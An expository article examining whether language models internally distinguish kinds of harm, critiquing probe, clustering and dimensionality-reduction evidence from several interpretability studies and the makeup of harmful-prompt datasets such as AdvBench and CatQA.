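# Testing whether a language model internally distinguishes kinds of harm

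## What it means for a model to distinguish kinds of harm

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Companies train the models behind chat assistants to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help robbing a bank. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes a request, and researchers generally find that harmful requests produce different numbers from harmless ones. Whether the numbers also differ by the kind of harm is much less settled. The model might represent fraud, hate speech and drug-making as different kinds of harm, or it might represent them all as simply harmful and distinguish only their topics. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reported what looked like sub-clusters among harmful instructions. Researchers can compare such groups with published lists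 of harm categories, called harm taxonomies.

Whether a model internally distinguishes kinds of harm matters to anyone who wants to monitor it. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that small detectors that read a model's internal numbers were somewhat less accurate than the best monitors that read the text, but cost a fraction as much to run. However, building one detector for fraud and another for hate speech is only worthwhile if the internal numbers differ between the two. The question also matters to auditors. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports safety results by category (hate, illicit, erotic and sensitive content). If a model internally divides harms differently, an audit by category could find no problems in any listed category and still miss requests that the safety training never reached.

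Guan and colleagues tested whether protection learned on one kind of harm carries over to another. They trained safeguards on cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, then tested them on harms outside that kind. Training on pairs of better and worse answers carried over best. Two methods that instead target the model's internal numbers carried over little, and after training on a single kind of harm they could leave the model less safe overall. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that editing a model's weights to make it refuse one category also affected refusals in neighbouring categories. A shared notion of harm would explain that, but so would separate notions that all feed the same refusal mechanism.

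### Activations, layers and token positions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model in the study by Hildebrandt and colleagues, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per list, so a request of 20 tokens yields 560 activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines larger models, which have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per list. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and "near", "far" and "cluster" refer to distances in that space.

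Anyone who studies activations therefore has to choose a layer and a token position, and the choice of position affects the results. In chat models, each token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so the last token of the request is the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. A few fixed template tokens follow to mark the start of the assistant's turn, and at the last of them the model computes the first token of its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, studied harmful requests that a model had answered when it should have refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused. At the last template token, they were closer to those for harmless requests the model had answered. So the same requests grouped by harmfulness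 at the first position and by what the model was about to do at the second.

### Directions, probes and clusters

A harm direction is the simplest summary of how harmful and harmless requests differ. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compute it at the request's last token, separately for each layer:

harm direction = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

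The subtraction goes number by number and gives a list as long as an activation. One can picture this list as an arrow from the centre of the harmless points to the centre of the harmful ones. If the harmful requests are all about fraud, the arrow is the harm direction for fraud.

To compare two such arrows, researchers use cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths: cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), where u · v multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, nearly the same direction. Perpendicular arrows give 0 and opposite ones −1. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction in Llama 2. In a space of thousands of dimensions two directions picked evenly at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a modest value can exceed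 chance. (Real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, which pushes the chance level up.)

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method of probing, which is to train a classifier on a model's representations to predict a property of interest. A linear probe is a simple classifier of this kind. It learns one weight for each number in the activation, and its score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A probe for fraud, for example, labels the input "fraud" if the score is above a cut-off and "not fraud" if it is below. Changing the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score, as Tsatsos points out, so the probe detects changes only along the direction of w.

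Clustering algorithms group activations by distance alone, without the labels that probes need. With k-means, the researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k centres. It assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres, so people usually run it several times. Hierarchical clustering starts with each activation in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at some height gives a set of clusters.

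Neither algorithm can indicate that the data contain no clusters. If k-means is set to find five clusters, it returns five even from a featureless cloud of points. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, notes that k-means gives little weight to whether gaps separate its clusters, which is fine for dividing customers into convenient segments but a problem for discovering divisions that are really there. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) therefore advises checking that the data have any cluster structure before clustering them.

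### Grouped, readable, used

"The model distinguishes fraud from drug crime" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another. It can mean that the activations form distinct groups, or that a probe can read the harm category off them, or that the model uses the category when it judges a request or answers it. ("Distinct groups" is itself loose. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that there is no agreed definition of a true cluster and that researchers should say which kind they are after. Here it means dense regions with sparser space between them.)

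A toy example shows how different these claims are. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, half about fraud and half about drugs, and half of each are questions and half are commands. Its activation is a single number, close to +10 for a question and −10 for a command, regardless of topic. K-means easily separates the activations into two groups, but each group is half fraud and half drugs, and a probe can predict the category no better than chance.

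Suppose the activation also has a second number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for fraud and between 1 and 2 for drugs. A probe with its cut-off at 1 can identify the category almost without error, even though fraud and drugs don't form separate clusters. The only two clusters are still questions and commands, because there is no gap at 1.

Suppose also that the layers that produce the answer don't use this second number. Setting it to 1 for every request would then leave every answer unchanged. We could read the category from the number, but the model would not be using it. To make the claim about use true, we would have to rewire the toy model so that changing the number changes what the model does, such as which warning it gives.

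Real models carry information they don't need. In an experiment with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode properties incidentally, without relying on them for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives leftovers from earlier processing as an example of information that later computation never accesses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested one model to see how far the components that a probe uses to detect whether a statement is true match those that affect the model's own true-or-false answer. They broke the activations into many simpler components and made two rankings, one by how closely each component aligned with the probe's weights and the other by how strongly it affected the answer. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent.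 Removing components that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing those that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

For harm in general, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, give a striking case. They trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions that had gone through further training on harmless data. Many of those versions refused much less, and one complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the request's last token the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. A readable distinction had stopped producing refusals. (The readout did weaken at the template's last token, in step with the loss of refusals.)

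Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's performance on its main task changes. Another method, called steering, adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Zhao and colleagues told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. Normally it answered "No". It answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction. This is good evidence that the model uses something like harmfulness in its judgments, but it does not show whether the model uses the difference between one kind of harm and another.

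### Four explanations of a sub-cluster

Suppose k-means splits a set of harmful requests into two clusters, one mostly about hacking and the other mostly about drugs. The model may have a category for each, but the split could also have more mundane explanations.

A clustering algorithm may separate a model's activations for hacking requests from those for drug requests for several reasons. The activations may form one continuous cloud that the algorithm had to split somewhere, with each group labelled by the type of request that happened to be more common in it. The prompts may differ in wording, for example if the hacking requests all begin "Write a script that" and many of the drug requests are short questions. The model may be registering subject matter, computers or drugs, regardless of harm, in which case a question about repairing a laptop would be grouped with the hacking requests.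 *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in the study of grammar: many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may only be recognising the word. Finally, the model may be distinguishing the requests by the kind of harm involved, which is the explanation of interest.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the prompts.

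| Explanation | New prompts from other sources | Same requests, reworded | Harmless requests on the same topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The link between clusters and categories disappears | Requests near the cut change sides | No gap here either |
| Prompt-set artifact | Grouping disappears | Grouping disappears or follows the new wording | Grouping stays if the wording stays |
| Subject matter | Grouping stays | Grouping stays | Grouping stays |
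| Kinds of harm | Grouping stays | Grouping stays | Grouping disappears or shrinks |

No single test is enough to show that a model distinguishes kinds of harm. Rewording the prompts exposes groupings that are artifacts of phrasing, but it can't separate differences in harm from differences in subject matter. Adding harmless prompts on the same topics can. For example, Park and colleagues match a request to claim someone's tax refund on a stolen ID with a request to file for one's own. But if the harmless prompts also keep the original phrasing, they don't rule out an artifact of that phrasing. New prompts have to come from other writers, or they will reuse the same templates. Even a grouping that recurs on new prompts may have no gap between its groups, because k-means tends to split an elongated cloud of points across the middle every time.

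Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not test kinds of harm. The probes scored above 98 percent on held-out requests from the collections used in training, but identified only 0 to 43 percent of harmful requests from other collections. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content with something innocent and keep the sentence, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. This swap changed the topic along with the harm, so it can test whether the probes relied on phrasing but cannot separate harm from subject matter. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the innocent versions as harmless. When the researchers reworded the innocent requests further, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 percent on the two collections they tested.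 Much of what the probes had learned was phrasing, and a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well on the original collections.

Tsatsos's results are less bleak. Tsatsos trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts that both contain alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). On these prompts, the probes clearly beat classifiers that saw only the text. On other collections the advantage was smaller in most cases, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes may therefore respond partly to harm and partly to wording. Similarly, hacking requests could form a separate cluster partly because they concern computers and partly because they are harmful. In that case, comparing them with harmless requests about computers would narrow the gap without closing it.

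## Clusters seen in two-dimensional maps of harmful requests

The sub-clusters that Hildebrandt and colleagues reported in January 2025 are groups of dots on two-dimensional maps. Drawing such a map for Qwen2-1.5B requires reducing the 1,536 numbers that the model holds for each request to two. That reduction or the choice of prompts could have produced the groups, in which case they would not be evidence about kinds of harm.

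### The sub-clusters in Qwen2-1.5B

Hildebrandt and colleagues studied six small chat models, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts made for testing attacks on chat models, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 everyday instructions. The researchers put equal numbers of both into a chat template and saved the models' activations at the last token, at two points in every layer. If that was the template's last token, as is usual, a sub-cluster there might reflect the kind of answer the model was about to give instead of a kind of harm.

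They then reduced the activations to two dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line along which the points vary most, then a second line at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. A PCA map shows each point's position along two of these lines. Two points are never further apart on the map than in the full space, so the map can miss a gap between groups, but any gap it shows is real. The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, bend the space, and Hildebrandt and colleagues credit these two with revealing sub-clusters. At layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B, the harmful requests fell into several groups, which the researchers suggested might be finer sub-features of harmful instructions.

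The only numbers in the study come from the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced to measure how well labelled classes separate. It first rescales each of the D dimensions to have mean 0 and standard deviation ½. Then:

GDV = (1/√D) × [(mean distance within classes) − (mean distance between classes)]

The first term is the mean distance between members of the same class, averaged over classes, and the second is the mean distance between members of different classes, averaged over pairs of classes. If there are two classes of equal size and all members of each class are at a single point, the rescaled points lie at −½ and +½ in every dimension. The distance within classes is then 0, the distance between them is √D, and the GDV is −1, the best score. Classes that overlap completely score 0. On artificial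 data, Schilling and colleagues got −0.72 for two well-separated round clusters and −0.14 for two that overlapped heavily.

For Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were −0.44 with PCA (layer 4), −0.71 with t-SNE (layer 2) and −0.89 with UMAP (layer 18). These scores measure how well harmful requests separate from harmless ones, so they don't show whether the harmful requests form clusters of their own. Hildebrandt and colleagues gave no score for the sub-clusters, and none of the three scores comes from layer 11. Each score is the best of up to 56 candidates, two for each of the model's 28 layers.

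Hildebrandt and colleagues also calculated the scores on the reduced data, although Schilling and colleagues had designed the GDV for unreduced activations because maps depend so much on the settings of the method that draws them. (Schilling and Patrick Krauss worked on both papers.) PCA scored worst in all six models, with best scores between −0.40 and −0.51, while UMAP's ranged from −0.65 to −0.89. Hildebrandt and colleagues took the better scores of t-SNE and UMAP as evidence that refusal is nonlinear, but both methods pull neighbours together, so they would outscore PCA even if refusal were linear.

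The sub-clusters may not correspond to kinds of harm, because the study's UMAP maps of the Bloom models also showed sub-clusters among the harmless instructions. Something unrelated to harm produced those, and it could have produced the sub-clusters among the harmful requests too.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

t-SNE works with neighbours. For each point i, it turns the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

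share of j for i = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance in the full space. The algorithm picks a separate width σᵢ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses through a setting called perplexity. It then averages the share of j for i with the share of i for j to get a target closeness for each pair. On the map, the closeness of two dots is proportional to 1 / (1 + squared distance). The algorithm moves the dots in small steps to bring their closeness as near to the targets as it can.

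UMAP works similarly. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, commonly 15, and weights each link by how much farther away that neighbour is than the nearest one. Then it pulls linked dots together on the map and pushes other dots apart. Both methods adjust to the local spacing of the points, so the width of a gap on the map is a poor guide to the width of any gap in the data.

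*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map can be a poor guide to how strongly the data are clustered. The key fact is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the formula for the shares, this multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. For example, t-SNE draws two separate clusters for two groups in which any two points are 1 apart if they are in the same group and 3 apart if they are not. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44. All the points are now almost equally far from one another, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues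 also built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real data set of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

Bergam and colleagues also prove that when all the points are nearly equidistant, tiny changes to them can turn any map t-SNE can produce into any other. In their demonstration, 200 points whose squared distances were within 1 percent of equal gave strikingly different maps. Many high-dimensional data sets are close to equidistant, but this has to be checked for a given model's activations. Adding points can also change the map. They drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, then placed one more at the overall mean. This single point destroyed the two islands on the t-SNE map but hardly affected the PCA map. With 2,225 BBC news articles, adding about 220 artificial points between the topics roughly halved the separation of the topics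 on the map.

A t-SNE map can't show a point as an extreme outlier, however far it lies from the other points in the data. In practice, t-SNE often places outliers within or at the edge of the nearest cluster, so a few unusual harmful requests could appear in a group to which they don't belong.

The proofs cover only t-SNE. In experiments, UMAP also produced much the same map for the impostor cells as for the real ones, and it was as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point affected it less, but it tended to place outliers deep inside clusters.

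The islands at layer 11 could still reflect real groups. Earlier theoretical work showed that t-SNE reliably displays clusters that are well separated in the original data. The impostor data sets also keep the order of the distances, so each point's nearest neighbours stay the same, and t-SNE can help filter out noise by ignoring a constant added to all distances. But one can't judge from the map how strong the groups are, because widely separated islands may correspond to a difference of 4 percent in distance, as in the example above.

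### What cluster validity indices measure

The obvious remedy is to calculate a cluster validity index, a number that measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, on the full activations. Three such indices are especially common.

For each point, the silhouette index compares a, the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, with b, the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the index is the mean score over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to members of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster.

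The Calinski-Harabasz index works with cluster centres. For n points in k clusters,

CH = [Σ (cluster size × squared distance from cluster centre to overall centre) / (k − 1)] / [Σ (squared distance from point to its cluster centre) / (n − k)]

A higher score is better, and there is no upper limit. The score is higher when the cluster centres are far apart compared with the scatter of points around them, and large clusters count for more.

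Lower values of the Davies-Bouldin index are better. For each pair of clusters, the sum of their mean distances from point to centre is divided by the distance between the two centres. The index is the average of each cluster's highest ratio. A single wide cluster nearby can therefore worsen a cluster's score, and the index tends to be lower when every cluster is well separated from all the others.

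None of the three tests for a gap. Suppose points lie evenly along a line one metre long, so that there are no clusters, and we cut the line in the middle. A point at the far left end has a mean distance of 25 cm to its own half and 75 cm to the other half, so its silhouette is (75 − 25) / 75 = 0.67. For a point at the middle of the left half, the distances are 12.5 cm and 50 cm, which gives 0.75. At the cut, both distances are 25 cm and the silhouette is 0. For a point x metres from the left end, the mean distance in metres is a = x² + (0.5 − x)² to its own half and b = 0.75 − x to the other half. The silhouette is 1 − a/b, and its mean for x between 0 and 0.5 is 2 − 1.25 ln 3, or about 0.63. By symmetry, the right half has the same mean.

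| Index | Best value | What it rewards | Evenly spread line, cut in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 1 | Points closer to their own cluster than to the next | 0.63 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | No limit | Distant centres, little scatter around them | About 294 for 100 points |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0 | No wide cluster close by | 0.5 |
| GDV | −1 | Short distances within classes, long ones between | −0.58 |

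All four scores look reasonably good. The Calinski-Harabasz value is roughly 3(n − 2), so adding points to the line raises it without limit. The GDV would still be −0.58 if the line ran diagonally across a two-dimensional map, a better score than any of the six models' PCA scores.

An index can also be low when the groups are clearly separate. In the shifted data from the t-SNE example, every point is closer to all members of its own group than to any member of the other, but the silhouette is only (10.44 − 10.05) / 10.44, or about 0.04. A round, featureless cloud in a thousand dimensions also scores close to 0 when cut in half, whereas the line scores 0.63. A raw score therefore means little until it is compared with the score for data of the same general shape without clusters, which null models provide.

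It also matters where the labels come from. Hildebrandt and colleagues scored labels that existed before anyone looked at the activations, and for such labels a GDV near 0 is what shuffling would give. Their −0.44 with PCA is therefore decent evidence that harmful and harmless prompts do separate, for whatever reason. If they had drawn borders around the islands at layer 11 and scored those, the number would have been good almost automatically, since the borders would have been chosen to fit the points. (Special significance tests exist for clusters found in this way.)

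An index is still useful for comparing partitions of the same data. Calculating the silhouette for the same activations divided into two, three or five clusters shows which division fits best, though some division always will. A more relevant comparison here is between grouping the same harmful requests by harm category and grouping them by their opening words. If the opening words fit the activations much better, the case for harm categories is weak.

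### Duplicates, stock openings and uneven topics in AdvBench

This is a real possibility with AdvBench. An appendix to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes how the requests were produced. The researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand. In each round they showed five of them at random to a language model without safety training and had it write ten more. A model that continues from five examples will tend to copy their form, and the 15 sample requests in the appendix fit this pattern. Four begin with "Create", three with "Develop" and two with "Write". Two ask for a virus, and two ask for a tutorial and start with the same six words.

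Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition across the whole set by comparing every prompt with every other. More than 45 percent of the AdvBench prompts had a near-identical partner, at a similarity of 0.95 or above. At 0.85, only about 11 percent had no partner. In an equally large sample of school mathematics problems, nearly 94 percent had none. (This doesn't mean that AdvBench contains only 57 different requests, since each group of partners still contributes at least one.)

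Near-duplicate prompts are the most direct cause of sub-clusters. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 AdvBench prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. If a model gives these nearly the same activations, the 15 nearest neighbours of each one can all be other bomb requests. UMAP would then have no links from the group to other prompts and would draw it as a separate cluster. Because 24 copies of any request, harmful or not, would also form a cluster, this one would not show that the model has a category for explosives.

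Stock openings affect larger groups of prompts. Particular commands can go with particular topics in AdvBench, even though all its prompts are commands, as Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench*. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), Young and Moody labelled 129 of the 520 prompts, about a quarter, as requests for executable code. These prompts tend to share an opening ("Write a script that"), a subject (computers) and a form of answer (code rather than prose). A sub-cluster of these prompts would match the label "hacking" very well, whichever of these features the model had picked up.

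Other phrases recur further inside the sentence. Golchin and Wetter found that "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions" were among the most common phrases in AdvBench and a second collection, HarmBench. Such wording strongly affects how models respond. When they used a language model to remove the alarming phrases from AdvBench prompts while keeping the intent, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent. The rewriting often also moved the request into an invented setting, such as a game world, so the prompts changed in more than phrasing. Still, if models react this strongly to cues in the wording, their activations could easily group by cue.

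Uneven topic coverage can also affect which clusters are missing from a map. Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts of ten earlier collections, including AdvBench, into 44 topics. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented, and self-harm was about a third as common as fraud. A frequent topic can form its own cluster, but a rare one has too few points to do so, and both t-SNE and UMAP tend to place scattered points within the main mass. So a map might show a cluster for hacking and none for self-harm even if the model represents the two equally distinctly.

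### Checking the prompts

The easiest check is to remove duplicates, and the method in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, can be applied directly. It first drops exact copies, then turns each remaining prompt into a list of numbers with a separate text-embedding model. It goes through the prompts in a fixed order and discards any whose cosine similarity to one already kept is 0.85 or more. A person then reads the remaining prompts. One can test such a filter by planting duplicates and seeing whether it catches them. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes such a test with 60 planted items, made from ten questions by copying, paraphrasing or changing the numbers.

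At a threshold of 0.99, the filter removes little more than copies. A low threshold also removes some prompts that only share a topic, which might break up a cluster that was about that topic, so it is better to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. A sub-cluster that disappears as soon as the near-identical prompts are removed was made of duplicates, but one that fades only at low thresholds is harder to judge.

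Researchers can control for stock openings by rewording the requests. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 harmful requests in 20 ways, including as questions, in slang, with misspellings and in other languages. Researchers can collect the activations for all versions and see whether a request stays in its cluster when its form changes. If all the questions group together and all the slang versions group elsewhere, the clusters follow form. The mildest rewordings are the most informative for small models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model may not be able to read a request in a cipher, in which case its activations don't show how it represents the content.

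Balancing goes further because it removes the link between topic and wording in advance. For example, researchers could collect five prompts for each combination of six harm categories, four openings and three sources, or 360 prompts in all. Each opening and each source would then appear equally often in every category. The researchers can score the full activations by category, by opening and by source, and compare each score with the score from shuffled labels. A high category score could not then result from some openings being more common in certain categories.

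No existing collection quite fits this design, but several supply parts of it. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each of 44 topics, all written as commands. The topics are balanced, but ten prompts are fewer than the 15 neighbours UMAP commonly uses, so a single topic could hardly form a separate cluster. The StrongREJECT collection of Souly and colleagues has 313 prompts, with at least 50 in each of six categories. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) labels each of its 100 distinct requests by category and source. Of these requests, 18 percent come from AdvBench, 27 percent come from HarmBench and a related competition, and the rest are new. Each also has a harmless partner on the same topic.

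Small sample size is a problem throughout. Safety datasets typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a fraction of those without explaining how they picked them (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*). A study that uses only AdvBench, removes duplicates and balances the categories might be left with a few dozen prompts per category at best, and hardly any for self-harm.

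## Fifty-five harm subcategories compared with a human taxonomy

CatQA, a collection of 550 harmful questions, covers its topics far more evenly than AdvBench does. It was introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) and has 11 harm categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions. Fraud and deception, for example, consists of identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting. If a model organises harm in the same way, its activations for phishing should resemble those for identity theft more than those for self-harm. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's groupings with CatQA's in an appendix and found no more agreement than expected by chance.

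### One probe per subcategory

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. At each layer they trained 55 linear probes, one per subcategory, to separate that subcategory's ten CatQA questions from ten Alpaca instructions. The probes took as input the output of the attention step, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, at every token instead of only the last.

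Accuracy on held-out data averaged about 0.90, and no probe fell below 0.84. The researchers must have measured accuracy per token, because they held out a tenth of the data, or two prompts per probe, and two prompts can only give an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1. If they also split the data by token, pieces of the same questions appeared in both the training and the test set, which would have made the test easy.

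The task was also easier than a name like "phishing probe" suggests. No probe had to tell one subcategory from another, so a probe could do well by detecting any sort of harm. It could also do well just by detecting questions, because all 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print begin with "How can I", whereas most Alpaca instructions are commands. Shah and colleagues also ran the probes on 300 texts from another collection and listed the ten words that each probe scored highest. The lists for weapons (layer 16) and data theft (layer 19) share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

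On other datasets, accuracy dropped to about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For this test, the researchers combined the 55 probes into one detector, which used the highest probe score, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. The detector did well on the mathematics but, in the early and late layers, missed many harmful prompts. So the probes were only moderately good at recognising harm in general, and neither test measured whether they could recognise a particular kind of harm.

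### Effective rank and the shared harmless baseline

The weights of the 55 probes at each layer give 55 directions. Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions these directions fill. They put the 55 lists of weights into a matrix and calculated its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅₅, from largest to smallest. Each squared singular value is the amount of the directions' total squared length that lies along one of 55 perpendicular axes. As in PCA, each axis captures as much as possible of what the earlier ones leave. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

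(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

where τ is the share of the total, often called the energy, that the m axes have to cover. At τ = 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the 55 directions are equally long and equally similar to one another, any two of them must then have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more.

This looks like good evidence that the model has one notion of harm and hardly distinguishes its kinds. But the design of the experiment pushes the result that way. The harmless examples came from Alpaca for every probe, so anything that distinguishes CatQA from Alpaca in general, whether harm or phrasing, affects all 55 directions. We can think of each direction as a sum:

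direction for a category = shared harm component + category residual

Suppose the shared harm component has length 3, and each category adds a residual of length 1 at right angles to it and to every other residual. Two category directions are then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9, although the similarity between their residuals is 0. Even if the residuals were opposite, as in (3, 1) and (3, −1), the directions' similarity would still be 0.8.

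The effective rank has the same problem. In toy data where each of 55 directions is the sum of a shared component of length 4.4 and an unrelated residual of length 1, the effective rank is 1 at 95 percent of the energy. Subtracting the mean of the 55 directions first raises it to 52. Shah and colleagues' formula does not subtract the mean, so an effective rank of 1 is compatible with 55 quite separate kinds of harm if the shared component is large.

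A small baseline makes the category directions somewhat similar even when they share no harm component. Suppose the "harmful" and "harmless" prompts all came from the same pool. The mean of ten harmless prompts would differ from the pool's true mean by some random error, and subtracting it would put the same error into every direction. Each category's mean, also taken over ten prompts, would have its own error of about the same size. In thousands of dimensions these errors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between any two directions would be about 0.5. This arithmetic applies to harm directions, which are differences between means, and trained probes follow it only roughly. Giving each category its own harmless prompts on the same topic removes most of the problem. CatQA has no such prompts, but *SafeSteer* (2025) used GPT-4 to write them for three of its categories.

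Shah and colleagues also changed the model's activations. Removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe answers to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests from 89 to 91 percent, and removing only the dominant direction had the same effect. A change of two answers is too small to show whether the other directions matter. Steering away from the dominant direction had a much larger effect, and at the best setting every answer was safe. The shared component therefore affects Llama's answers, but it is still unclear whether the residuals do.

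### Scoring the agreement between two groupings

To compare the probes with CatQA's broad categories, Shah and colleagues ran k-means on the 55 lists of weights at each layer. They scored the resulting clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of items. Let S be the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings. Let A be the number that share a group in the first grouping, B the number that share one in the second, and T the number of all pairs. If we shuffle the items at random and keep the group sizes, S averages E = A × B / T. The index is

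adjusted Rand index = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0.

If a clustering algorithm separates three fraud requests from three drug requests but puts one of each in the wrong cluster, one cluster has two fraud requests and one drug request, and the other has the reverse. Of the 15 pairs of requests, 6 share a topic and 6 share a cluster, but only 2 share both. Chance would give E = 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4 pairs that share both, so the index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = −0.11.

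The score is negative because having four of the six requests in the right place is the worst possible result. Six requests can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. One split matches the topics perfectly, and the other nine each have one request swapped each way. The average score over all ten splits is (1 − 9 × 0.11) / 10, or 0.

Normalized mutual information is a common alternative, based on how much knowing an item's group in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other:

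normalized mutual information = 2 × I(U, V) / (H(U) + H(V))

H(U) and H(V) are the uncertainties about an item's group in groupings U and V, and I(U, V) is how much knowing one group reduces the uncertainty about the other. In the example, each uncertainty is 1 bit and the reduction is 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.08. This is the lowest possible score for two splits into threes, though it looks like faint agreement. The adjusted Rand index was the better choice, also because the chance level of this score rises when there are many small groups. Two random divisions of 55 items into eleven groups of five score about 0.41 on average, so a result of 0.4 on Shah and colleagues' data would not have been evidence of agreement.

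Its average over the 32 layers was about 0.0003, with a high of 0.072 at layer 18 and a low of −0.056 at layer 19. If k-means also produced eleven clusters of five, 0.072 means that about 15 of the 110 pairs in the same CatQA category shared a cluster, compared with 8 expected by chance. Random groupings of that shape typically score about 0.026 away from zero, and clusters of uneven size vary more, so the best of 32 layers could easily reach 0.07 by chance.

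### Reasons for a score near zero

The result shows that these clusters don't follow CatQA's categories. It is much weaker evidence that Llama doesn't distinguish kinds of harm, partly because each probe had so little data. Many directions in 4,096 dimensions can separate ten questions from ten instructions. When Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, they still got an accuracy of about 0.87. The weights that k-means grouped were therefore one solution among many, and they may have depended more on the ten questions than on the subcategory. Training two phishing probes on different questions would show how much the choice of questions matters. If the two were no more similar to each other than to the tax planning probe, no clustering algorithm could recover the categories from the weights.

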